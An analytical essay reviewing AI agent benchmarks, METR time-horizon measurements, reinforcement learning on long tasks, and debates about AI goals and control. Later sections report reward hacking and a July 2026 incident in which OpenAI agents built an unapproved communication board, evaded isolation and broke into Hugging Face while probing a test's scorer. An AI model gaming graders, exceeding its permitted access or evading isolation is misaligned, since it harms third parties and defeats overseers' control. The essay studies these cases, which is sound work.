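For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-sharing site and a system for managing a shop's web pages. Agents could change these sites without harming anyone, and the researchers could reset them afterwards. One of their 812 tasks was to find the art museums in Pittsburgh, plan a short route between them on a map, and add the route to a file in a code project. For most tasks that involved changing a site, a program scored the result, for example by checking whether a new post was in the right forum and contained the right question.

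The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.4 per cent of the tasks. Five computer science graduate students tried 170 of them and completed 78 per cent, taking an average of 110 seconds per task. Half of the students' failures were slips, such as giving a distance when the task asked for a travel time. The agent worked in a simple loop of up to 30 actions, and a run ended early if it kept repeating an action or produced three invalid ones in a row.

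One line of the prompt changed the scores considerably. Some tasks were deliberately impossible, so the researchers told the model to stop if it believed a task could not be done. With this instruction, GPT-4 gave up on 55 per cent of the possible tasks. Removing it raised GPT-4's overall success rate from 11.7 to 14.4 per cent, although the model recognised fewer of the impossible tasks. GPT-3.5's rate fell from 8.8 to 6.2 per cent, because most of the extra points it gained with the instruction came from stopping at impossible tasks. GPT-4's success rate was therefore about a third higher than GPT-3.5's with the instruction and more than double without it.

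Zhou and colleagues wrote many tasks as variations on a template. One template asked the agent to copy code projects into the user's account. Copying a single named project was easy, but copying every project belonging to Facebook required repeating the same operation many times. Of the 61 templates on which the models had some success, GPT-4 completed every variation of only four. An agent that completes one version of a task and fails another usually has the necessary knowledge but uses it unreliably, as the capability explanation would predict.

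### GAIA: easy for people, hard for agents

In November 2023, researchers from Meta, Hugging Face and AutoGPT published *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier et al., 2023), a test of AI assistants with 466 questions that are simple for people but tedious to answer. The answers are short and factual, but the web does not state them in plain text. Level 1 questions, such as how many people enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne, generally take at most five steps and one tool. Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and several tools, and Level 3 questions can take any number of steps and tools. One Level 3 question requires the assistant to identify an astronaut in a NASA photograph, find out which group of astronauts he trained with, and work out which member of that group spent the least time in space.

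The researchers tested GPT-4 alone, AutoGPT running on GPT-4, and GPT-4 with plugins, add-ons that let ChatGPT browse the web, read files or run code. AutoGPT chose its own tools, while for GPT-4 with plugins a person chose either ChatGPT's data-analysis mode or up to three add-ons that seemed right for each question.

| Share of questions answered correctly | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
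| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with plugins chosen by a person | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |

At Level 2, AutoGPT answered one question out of 245. Mialon and colleagues wrote that it disappointed even at Level 1 compared with GPT-4 alone, but it scored higher there in their own results. Across all levels, AutoGPT got about 4.7 per cent of questions right and GPT-4 alone about 4.2 per cent, so the loop and its tools added almost nothing. AutoGPT took 7.6 minutes on an average Level 1 question, longer than people did, while GPT-4 with plugins took about 40 seconds.

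GPT-4 with plugins and AutoGPT offer a nearly direct comparison between a bounded service and an open-ended agent built on the same model. With plugins, a person picks the tools and the model answers one question. GPT-4 got about 15 per cent of the questions right this way, three times as many as AutoGPT. This supports the demand claim for 2023, since someone with questions like these had little reason to prefer AutoGPT.

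The comparison has several weaknesses. Mialon and colleagues called the plugin score an "oracle" estimate because they chose the plugins by hand and the available plugins kept changing. They suspected that AutoGPT's settings for calling GPT-4 had hurt its results. The questions were also short enough for a person to choose tools for each one, whereas an agent is meant to save effort on jobs with too many steps for that. The human scores are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers had repaired or removed questions on which their annotators disagreed.

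GAIA is also relevant to the control claim. AutoGPT saved its reasoning as plain text, but Mialon and colleagues found its output much longer, denser and harder to interpret than GPT-4's. People may not want to check a log that long, even if they can read each line.

Scores have risen a great deal since 2023. In June 2026, a company's system combining several models reached 93 per cent on the official *GAIA Leaderboard*, about the human level. That leaderboard shows only each entrant's best run, and independent tests have given lower scores, such as 65 per cent on GAIA's public questions for the best run in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, puts the best WebArena agents at 35 to 45 per cent, but that figure is second-hand and probably out of date.

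### Twelve tasks from ARC Evals

In December, ARC Evals, the Alignment Research Center team that had tested GPT-4 before its release, published a fuller study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). The team has since become METR, known for measuring how long a task AI agents can complete. The study examined how close agents were to surviving without human help. As in the team's earlier test, that meant earning money and setting up copies of themselves, but it also meant changing strategy when an approach failed. Once a system can do this, it becomes much harder to limit what else it might do.

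The researchers chose twelve tasks that they considered easier than that. The easiest were to find a piece of information on a computer or a website. Others involved setting up online services and software, and the hardest combined research, programming and, in one case, the simulated deception of a volunteer who had agreed to take part. The researchers tried four agents on every task:

- GPT-4 in a simple wrapper, which could run commands on a computer and write down its reasoning.
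- GPT-4 in a fuller wrapper, which could also browse the web and hand subtasks to fresh copies of itself.
- A pre-release version of GPT-4 in nearly the same fuller wrapper.
- Anthropic's Claude in the fuller wrapper.

Nine of the 48 runs succeeded and three more succeeded in part. All four agents completed the easiest task, and none completed any of the eight hardest. The study's results table identifies the agents only by number, but its descriptions of individual runs show which agent each number refers to. GPT-4 completed four tasks in the fuller wrapper and two in the simple one. Claude completed two, and the pre-release GPT-4 completed one. With so few tasks, these differences are only suggestive.

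OpenAI had trained the released version of GPT-4 further to be helpful and harmless, without aiming at tasks like these. Kinniment and colleagues took the gap between the two versions as a possible sign that ordinary further training can make a model a better agent. However, the released version also had a much larger context window, which would help with long tasks.

The main text gives no human score for comparison, but many of the failures it describes resemble AutoGPT's. More than half of one agent's failures ended in a loop. Agents also invented results, including the names and email addresses of a company's employees, and wrongly attributed errors in their code to their login details. When an agent handed a subtask to a new copy of itself, it often left out account details the copy needed. BabyAGI's wrapper had similarly lost information between calls, but here the model wrote the handover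 message itself and was responsible for the omission.

Loops are hard to attribute to a single cause. The researchers had set the models to pick the most probable token every time, so that others could repeat the runs. This may have encouraged loops, since a nearly unchanged prompt then tends to produce the same reply. Zhou and colleagues had tested GPT-3.5 with and without randomness and found almost no difference. It completed 6.2 per cent of tasks with randomness and 6.3 per cent without. But their wrapper stopped runs that repeated themselves, so the result may not apply to agents that can loop for longer.

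People also watched the runs and checked actions that could affect the outside world. They overrode the models' refusals because the study measured ability, not willingness. A trained refusal therefore gives limited protection when someone else controls the wrapper.

Kinniment and colleagues concluded that their agents were far from surviving on their own, and that casual users of the same models were highly unlikely to get much closer without training the models further. They warned against treating the results as an upper limit, because someone could write a better wrapper, train the same model further, or build an agent on a larger model. A failure shows only that one combination of model, wrapper and prompt did not do the task. The researchers did not think their tests gave good assurance about the next generation of models unless developers also ran tests during training.

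### Too many errors or a missing ability

Success fell as tasks needed more steps, most clearly in GAIA. The results for GPT-4 with plugins fit the compounding-error formula. If a Level 2 question takes twice as many steps as a Level 1 question, its success rate should be the square of the Level 1 rate, or 9.2 per cent. The measured rate was 9.7 per cent. The match is partly luck, since the levels cover ranges of steps and the higher ones also need more tools. A decline with length alone does not favour the capability explanation, because an agent that cannot keep track of its progress would also do worse on longer tasks.

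People's scores fell only from 94 per cent on Level 1 questions to 87 per cent on Level 3 questions, although the Level 3 questions took them almost three times as long. People also misread pages and click on the wrong things, so they must notice and repair most of their mistakes. This suggests that agents struggled both because they made errors and because they failed to recover from them. Zhou and colleagues similarly suggested that the models lacked "active exploration and failure recovery".

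Whether this counts as missing agency depends on whether recovery is a separate ability or a skill that improves along with a model's other skills. Some evidence supports the second view. In Yang and colleagues' household games, GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at ignoring bad advice and judging when a chore was done. GPT-4 with web browsing could also change its approach. When a GAIA question asked about the colour of an object at the end of the film Goldfinger, GPT-4 searched for the object, learned that it was a parachute, and then searched for the parachute's colour. These examples, like Voyager's earlier results, suggest that GPT-4 had such abilities, though it may have used them too rarely to sustain a long run.

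A better test would run a weaker and a stronger model in the same wrapper at several task lengths, to see whether the stronger model's lead grows with length, as the capability explanation predicts. None of the four studies reported this. GAIA provides a partial substitute, because it tested both GPT-4 and a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, without tools. GPT-4 Turbo scored 13.0 per cent at Level 1 and 5.5 per cent at Level 2, against GPT-4's 9.1 and 2.6, so its score rose from about 1.4 times GPT-4's to 2.1 times. But variation between runs could account for much of this increase. Without tools, the models also had to answer largely from memory, so their scores are weak evidence of how well either would have managed a long series of actions.

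## Coding agents: the same simple loop with stronger models

Coding agents are wrapped agents that read, change and run software. Their work, like an agent's work in Minecraft, can be checked quickly. Between 2024 and 2026, developers tried different wrappers around the same model and different models in the same wrapper, which came close to the comparison missing in 2023.

### A familiar loop

Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, defines agents as large language models "calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The definition fits AutoGPT equally well.

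Suppose a user reports that a program crashes on dates in February. The wrapper sends the model the report and a list of tools. The model asks to search the code for the function that reads dates, and the wrapper runs the search and adds the result to the prompt. The model then opens the file, changes a line, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again, until it replies that it has finished. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes ReAct, one of METR's two standard wrappers, as consisting only of this cycle. OpenAI's Codex is also a simple loop, with a better tool for editing files. Anthropic's Claude Code has a simple main loop that can start further agents to search the code or plan, as AutoGPT could. Both Codex and Claude Code have long prompts that include advice to keep a to-do list.

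The main change around this loop was in how much text the model could take in and how long it could run. AutoGPT squeezed its instructions, memories and recent history into about 3,000 tokens. Models in 2026 commonly accept 200,000 or more, so an agent's full history usually fits. METR allowed 8 million tokens per task for Claude Opus 4.5, while a fifty-step AutoGPT run at 4,000 tokens a step used about 200,000. Resending a long history at every step would be expensive, but providers now store the computation from earlier calls and reuse it. An Anthropic engineer quoted by Willison said this reuse is what makes products like Claude Code feasible.

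Even a large context window fills up eventually. The wrapper then replaces the older history with a summary, which developers call compaction, and the summary can leave out something important. In February 2026, a user named Summer Yue told OpenClaw, a popular general-purpose agent that runs on the user's computer, to suggest which emails to delete but not to act without permission. The inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, the summary left out the instruction, and the agent began deleting emails. Yue sent several messages telling it to stop, then had to run to the computer. PumpGPT lost track of its file in much the same way, so larger windows had postponed AutoGPT's memory problem without solving it.

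### Better code around the same model

SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton introduced in 2023, became the standard test of coding agents. It contains 2,294 past bug reports and feature requests from twelve Python projects. For each one, the system being tested receives the report and the project's code, and has to write a change that passes hidden tests.

In early attempts, ordinary code picked out files that looked relevant, and the model had to write the whole fix in one reply. Claude 3 Opus solved 3.8 per cent of the problems this way, and GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.3 per cent. In 2024, John Yang, Carlos Jimenez and others at Princeton put the same models into a loop called SWE-agent, with tools they designed for language models rather than people. Claude 3 Opus then solved 10.5 per cent, and GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.5 per cent.

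SWE-agent's tools showed the model 100 lines of a file at a time and rejected edits that broke the code's syntax. On a subset of 300 problems, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18 per cent with the full set of tools and 11 per cent with only an ordinary command line. Without the syntax check, it solved 15 per cent. It did worse with a search tool that made it step through results one by one than with no search tool. AutoGPT's developers had little time to get details like these right.

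The study strongly supports the wrapper explanation, since GPT-4 Turbo solved more than nine times as many problems when only the wrapper changed. But the best wrapper of early 2024 still failed on seven out of eight problems.

### Better models in the same code

In 2025, the SWE-agent developers released mini-SWE-agent, whose core is about 100 lines of Python. It drops SWE-agent's special tools, so the model can only type commands into a command line, and the program adds each result to the history. The developers use it to compare models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems screened by human programmers. A late-2024 version of GPT-4o solved about 22 per cent of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, about 53 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, about 74 per cent. The program around the model was much simpler than AutoGPT's, and nearly all of this improvement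 came from the models.

The exact scores are less reliable than they look. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and recommended that developers stop using it. The audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflates scores. Of the 138 often-failed problems it examined, at least 59 per cent (about 82, or a sixth of the whole set) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores. Memorised answers distort comparisons between models more than SWE-agent's comparison between wrappers, because a model has seen the same training text whichever wrapper it runs in.

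METR's comparison of wrappers avoids some of these problems, because METR keeps its tasks private where it can. Its researchers ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in both Codex and METR's other standard wrapper, Triframe. To see whether a difference could be due to chance, they repeatedly resampled the results and recalculated the scores. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of these samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 per cent, and neither difference was statistically significant. The commercial wrappers showed no clear advantage, even though their makers had optimised them for those models. METR pointed out that developers had built them mainly for work with a person who checks in, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to reply.

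Before every action, Triframe uses one model call to get strategic advice, several to propose actions, and several more to rate the proposals, then carries out only the best one. This is close to Drexler's role architecture, except that no person chooses among the proposals. In preliminary measurements, GPT-5 did better in Triframe and Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct. Separate roles therefore had no consistent advantage or disadvantage, and Drexler's case for them requires little more than that they not be consistently worse.

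Some researchers think wrappers still matter a great deal. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, using data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, concluded that in some cases the choice of wrapper matters nearly as much as the choice of model. The essay *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* credits much of the recent progress in everyday use to Claude Code and Codex, and criticizes METR for not testing models inside them. A METR researcher replied in the comments that METR had done so. The findings are compatible if a bad wrapper does a lot of harm and improving a decent one helps little. AutoGPT's wrapper in April 2023 was a bad one, since it often hid the agent's recent work from the model.

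### How long a task agents can finish

METR's time horizon makes it possible to compare GPT-4 with its successors on one scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*, which in its simplest form is

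ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *k* · ln(*h* / *t*).

The constant *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is half, so *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon. The horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, and agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

| Model | Date | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
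| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The increase from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours is about eight doublings in three years, or one every four to five months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. METR does most of its measurements in simple loops, so GPT-4's score suggests that a sound wrapper would not have made AutoGPT work. If *k* is 1, an agent with a horizon of 3.5 minutes finishes a one-hour task about 5 per cent of the time. METR's tasks don't include market research, but comparing five bicycle pumps could easily take a person an hour.

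GPT-5's results also show that the compounding-error formula is too simple. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes on an earlier version of the tasks. In that test, GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt were a coin toss, six attempts would all come out the same way only about 3 per cent of the time. Many failures therefore happened because something about the task was beyond the model, not because of bad luck over a long run.

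The highest figures in the table are the least certain. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its suite has too few tasks that the best models fail. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) adds that the results increasingly depend on choices in the analysis. The correction of one mistake in March 2026 lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent, so the table's 2025 figures, which predate it, are probably somewhat high.

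Doublings of the time horizon may not all represent the same amount of progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them thirty, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 was near the bottom of the two-to-thirty-minute range, so a modest improvement in the models could have produced much of the early rise in time horizons. The essay *How to game the METR plot* argues that companies train their models on the same kinds of tasks that METR tests, so the results may not carry over to other work.

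Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated from companies' records of their own work that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. On METR's chart, Mythos Preview succeeds at the same rate on tasks of four hours. Part of the gap comes from how METR measures task length. The people it pays are new to each project, so they take longer than someone who knows the code, and the tasks are tidier than real work. Naam argues that the gap is too large for these differences to explain, and that it is growing.

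A November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports faster progress on longer tasks. Between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate doubled for the shorter tasks and grew 2.7 times for the longer ones, as the capability explanation predicts. By the compounding-error formula, a rate of 46 per cent would fall to 21 per cent on tasks twice as long, but the agents' estimated rate was 35 per cent. The agents may be catching more of their mistakes, as people do. However, OpenAI was measuring its own products, and the longer tasks may include easier kinds of work. Its agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code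 for running models.

These agents also have paying customers, which AutoGPT never had in large numbers. In February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Code's annualized revenue was more than $2.5 billion. This revenue is stronger evidence against the demand claim than AutoGPT's GitHub stars were. However, people typically use Claude Code for one job at a time and check the work as it goes, so many customers may be buying something closer to a service than to a unified agent.

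Long unattended jobs are becoming more common too. In *My agents are working. Are yours?*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes how agents compiled research reports while he was hiking. He thought each report would have taken him a week. Another agent took less than an hour to build a search system for his newsletter archive, which he had failed to get Claude to do for several years. This is one enthusiast's account, and his company makes Claude, but the jobs are close to what AutoGPT's users had asked for.

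### Training on long tasks

The comparison between models does not settle whether the capability or the missing-agency explanation is right, because developers changed how they trained the models. GPT-4 had learned mostly by predicting text and then from human ratings of its answers. From about 2024, companies also relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to how well its attempts at a task turn out, and applied it to long tasks with tools.

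Companies publish few details, but the general method is well known. The developer starts with a task that a computer can check, such as a software project with a known bug and a set of tests that fail until someone fixes it. The model works on the task in a loop with tools, much as it would for a customer. It picks its words with some randomness, so ten attempts take ten different courses. After each attempt, a program runs the tests and assigns a reward, say 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. The training software then changes the model's parameters to make the choices in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. In one of the simplest versions, each attempt changes the parameters, θ, by an amount proportional to

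(*R* − *b*) · Σ ∇ log π(*a*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ).

Here *R* is the attempt's reward and *b* is the average reward for the task. The term π(*a*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to its choice *a*ᵢ after reading the text *s*ᵢ, and ∇ gives the direction of change in θ that would raise the logarithm of that probability fastest. The sum runs over every choice the model made. If two of ten attempts pass, *b* is 0.2, so each success gets a weight of 0.8 and each failure −0.2. The developer repeats this with a very large number of tasks.

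The reward comes only at the end of an attempt, but it affects every choice the model makes during it. If attempts pass more often when the model rereads an error message or abandons a failing approach, training strengthens those habits. According to the missing-agency explanation, the models of 2023 lacked these abilities, so it is impossible to tell from a higher score whether they or greater accuracy mattered more.

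The essay *METR Time Horizons* reports that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and now grow about tenfold. General improvement was therefore letting models finish longer tasks before this kind of training became common, which favours the capability explanation. The later acceleration is consistent with a contribution from reinforcement learning, and the essay predicts slower growth once that training takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. But progress was less sudden than it might have been if models had lacked only one faculty. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen good arguments that scaling up reinforcement learning could bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025. Progress was somewhat faster than before, but without any very large jumps, and GPT-5's horizon at the time was a little over two hours on METR's scale.

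Newer results suggest that the gains are largest where computers can check the work. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) updated METR's measurements with a new suite of longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models are weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are compatible with a version of the missing-agency explanation in which models can pursue a goal well if something outside them can confirm success, but are poor at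 deciding for themselves what counts as success.

The training also weakens the argument behind the model claim. Drexler had reasoned in early 2023 that models have no preferences about the world because training rewards only the prediction of text. Reinforcement learning on agent tasks rewards a model for producing an outcome, such as a project whose tests pass. This doesn't show that the model wants passing tests when no one has given it a task. It may have learned only a tendency to finish whatever task is in the prompt. But Drexler's argument no longer applies to the models that people use as agents.

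The reward can also teach the wrong behavior, because a model that satisfies the checker without doing the job gets the same reward as one that does the job. Researchers call this reward hacking, and METR looks for it in its test runs before publishing a score. Reward hacking persists in the newest models. In late November 2026, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. He found it very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, and complained that it often does more than the user asked for.

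### The July 2026 incident

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 went much further than that. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had approved. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. Training on automatic rewards would plausibly encourage an interest in the scorer, since a model that knows what a checker accepts can earn more reward, but METR's finding does not prove that training was the cause.

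Commenters on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, disagreed about what the incident meant. One group saw misaligned agency and argued that the agents' choice to break into another company's systems mattered more than their skill. On this view, the incident counts against the model claim, because the intermediate aim came from the agents and not from their instructions. One commenter disagreed and compared the agents to botnets and scanning tools, which also run in a loop, carry out a task and sometimes do more damage than their programmers intended. Another called that comparison a category error, because nobody programs a language model the way people program a scanner, and a scanner cannot pursue goals that no human programmed into it.

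The model claim can still hold in a narrow form after the incident, because the agents' interest in the scorer served a task that people had set. Hundreds of agents shared an aim that nobody had given them, which would count heavily against the claim if each had arrived at it separately. But the agents were writing to each other, so the idea could have spread through their messages. This defence gives little reassurance about safety. Drexler had argued that a system with a bounded task, such as translation, has no use for aims like gathering resources. These agents also had a bounded task, yet they broke into another company's computers in pursuit of it.

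OpenAI had also switched off some of the model's usual guardrails so that it would do cybersecurity work. Several commenters thought this made the incident weak evidence about whether developers can align a model, since the company had removed part of what it normally relies on. If the guardrails were separate filters, though, switching them off left the model itself unchanged, and what the agents did is still evidence of how it behaves without those filters.

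The control claim holds up less well. Investigators could read the agents' messages, and METR used them a month after the attack to reconstruct what had happened. But nobody was reading them in time to stop the attack, which ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Drexler's safeguards include limiting what each component can learn from the others, and the agents got around that barrier when they set up their board.

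## How optimists read the failures

Coding agents eventually did much of what AutoGPT had promised, but in 2023 people had only its failures to interpret. Several writers were hopeful about language models and agents for different reasons, which readers often confuse. Drexler thought that language models had shown intelligence without goals, and that open-ended agents were a poor way to use that intelligence. The writer Sarah Constantin thought that agents built on language models lacked abilities a dangerous agent would need. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought that such agents made AI safer, because people could read their goals. Only Constantin's optimism depended much on agents being weak.

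### Drexler: intelligence without goals

Drexler seems never to have discussed AutoGPT by name. He did not mention it in July 2023, when he went through his 2019 report section by section to see what language models had changed. It does not appear in the titles of the essays in his online series *AI Prospects* from June 2024 to June 2025, or in his two later essays on AI and goals. Readers have to infer his view of it from what he wrote about agents in general.

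In July 2023 he judged that the report's general picture fitted reality quite well, although language models were nothing like what he had expected. They had acquired broad, human-like knowledge with little or no practice at acting in the world. In 2019 he had thought such knowledge might require a lot of reinforcement learning in realistic environments, which he considered more dangerous than further training on particular tasks. A model that learned from text first would need less of this reinforcement learning.

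He also conceded that a single broadly capable model significantly, though not decisively, undercut his argument that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. He thought general agents might be easier to develop than he had believed, and he expected people to build them. But he still knew of "no persuasive argument for the superior value (or safety!) of powerful, unitary AI agents". He blamed their appeal on inertia, bragging rights and a habit of picturing AI as a person.

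AutoGPT's failures add little to this case, because Drexler was comparing designs and had never said that agents would not work. When he used the GPT-4 base model, the version before any training on human ratings, he found that it rapidly drifted away from any character it was playing. This is not good evidence that missing agency explains why AutoGPT's long runs drifted, because AutoGPT ran on chat models, which Drexler described as having a more stable character. Ordinary further training had apparently supplied some of what the base model lacked.

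A reader replied to him that an agent told simply to earn money, with little or no supervision, would be enormously valuable to its owner. The reader granted that services could do everything the productive economy needs, but argued that they could not give a person who just wants more money what he wants.

The gap described in the reply is real, because the human choice that makes Drexler's design safe also takes up human time. If an agent earned one dollar a day after computing costs, ten thousand of them running unsupervised would bring in $10,000 a day, provided the market could absorb them. A service that earned the same dollar but took ten minutes of its owner's attention a day would not be worth running. In the weeks after AutoGPT's release, Amjad Masad, who runs the programming company Replit, called making money the ultimate test for a language-model agent. The agents of 2023 were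 too unreliable to pass it.

Drexler named "money-maximizers" as a hard problem in 2019, so he would presumably not deny that people are tempted to build them. The disagreement is over whose interests count, because an agent can be a bad choice for society and an excellent one for its owner, and owners decide what to buy. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his recent work, lists the question of when people might still want agents among those he leaves underexplored, according to a summary posted beneath it.

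Other readers argued about war. One thought that a unified agent would observe, decide and act faster than a system of separate roles, so people would need friendly agents to defend them from hostile ones. Another answered that a weapon that kept modifying itself could never pass an acceptance test, because the system delivered would no longer be the one tested, and that only an army that was already losing would use it. A third replied that an army gains an advantage by automating slightly more than its rival, which pushes both toward full automation. AutoGPT was far too slow and error-prone to provide evidence for any of these arguments.

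In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) argued that a system's goals depend on how it was selected. Evolution selects organisms that survive and reproduce, so all of animals' mental abilities developed to serve survival. Developers select parameters that do well on tasks, without scoring the system's own survival. He compared AI systems to domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and pleasing. He argued that AI systems have "responsive agency" by default, meaning that they apply their intelligence when someone prompts them or gives them a role.

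In a footnote, Drexler called the exceptions "contingent agency". A system may come to pursue goals or protect itself because of reinforcement learning, because it imitates the goal-directed people in its training text, because of economic pressure, or because its designers built it to maintain a goal. AutoGPT fits the last case. Drexler found the distinction reassuring because developers and governments can address risks that arise from particular conditions, but would find it harder to counter a drive inherent in intelligence.

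But those conditions have become common. Companies now routinely train models on long tasks and sell them as agents. These are choices, so the risk remains contingent in Drexler's sense. If every leading company makes the same choices for commercial reasons, though, the risk may be nearly as hard to avoid as an inherent one. Drexler also argued that training a system to win a game does not train it to want to play. The reward does measure only winning, but the system could still learn to want to play.

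Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, published by January 2026, treats recent products as confirming his view. He wrote that systems with several components had become dominant, and that "agentic" workflows organise task-focused behaviour instead of the pursuit of independent goals. He was right that customers mostly give coding agents one job at a time. But those agents mostly run as a single loop, without the competing proposers and critics he recommends.

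He also claimed that designers can disrupt collusion between AI components by giving them opposing roles, training them differently and restricting their communication. The Hugging Face attack about half a year later showed that restrictions on communication can fail. It provided no evidence about opposing roles or varied training, because the agents were taking a cybersecurity test, not criticising one another's plans.

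Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose agents worked while he hiked, found much of Drexler's framework sensible. In the same issue of his newsletter, he wrote that he would probably build "lieutenant agents" to hand out work while he slept, and that he expected soon to be surrounded by systems working "for my ends and theirs". Someone can evidently like Drexler's plan for society and still want to use the kind of agent Drexler advises against.

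### Constantin: what wrapped models lacked

In spring 2023, Constantin published an essay on why she was not an "AI doomer", meaning someone who expects AI to destroy humanity. She agreed that a sufficiently powerful, goal-driven AI would threaten humanity's existence, that people would probably be unable to stop it, and that building one is physically possible. But she did not expect such an AI in the 2020s, and probably not in the 2030s, because it would first need causal models and goals that survive a change in how it represents the world. She thought the AI of the time was nowhere near having either, and that wrapping a model in a program like AutoGPT would not supply them.

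A causal model lets a system predict the effects of its actions, which takes more than knowing which events usually occur together. For example, a falling barometer usually precedes a storm, so a system that had learned only that association might try to cause a storm by pushing the needle down, which wouldn't work.

The less familiar requirement is that a system keep its goals as its understanding changes. Suppose a system's goal is to collect gold, which it recognises as a heavy yellow metal. When it learns chemistry, it has to apply that goal to the element with 79 protons and ignore anything that only looks similar. A system that cannot do this might lose its goal, or acquire a different one, whenever it learns something important, so it could hardly carry out a plan that took years.

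AutoGPT's failures do not show that either ability was missing. An agent with an excellent causal model would still search for the same pumps twice if its prompt left out the first search. AutoGPT's goals did not shift because the wrapper repeated the sentences stating them in every cycle. A better test would involve a discovery that made those sentences out of date, but AutoGPT's runs rarely lasted long enough for one.

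Another person argued in an online exchange about AutoGPT that if GPT-4 had the raw ability to find its way around the world, even a crude wrapper should bring it out. People can therefore probably stop worrying about a model once the first simple attempt to turn it into an agent fails. The evidence for this is mixed. Voyager did far better than an AutoGPT-style agent using the same GPT-4, so a first attempt can fall far short of what a model can do. But ARC Evals' better wrappers did not get GPT-4 anywhere near surviving on its own.

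The same person thought that if ever larger models kept failing in the same way, this would be evidence about the whole approach. Later models instead succeeded in loops simpler than AutoGPT's, which by this reasoning should have revived the worry.

Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Constantin in April 2023. He agreed that AutoGPT lacked robust goals and called this "a key and perhaps fatal weakness". However, he expected wrappers to provide goals as robust as people's, which are not perfectly robust either. He thought nobody would manage this in a day, but that the whole internet would after years of tinkering. He also could not see how a system could have a working model of the world that left out cause and effect, so he expected causal understanding to improve along with the models, without anyone adding it on purpose.

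Mowshowitz and Constantin also disagreed about the financial incentives to solve these problems. As he understood her, she thought the incentives were not very strong, which would give her long timeline some support from the demand claim. He was confident that she was wrong, because working agents would be so useful that companies would pursue them even at the risk of disaster. He had some hope, though not a lot, that the missing abilities would be hard to add to language models. If they were, he thought, it would be because the problem was very difficult, not because nobody had tried.

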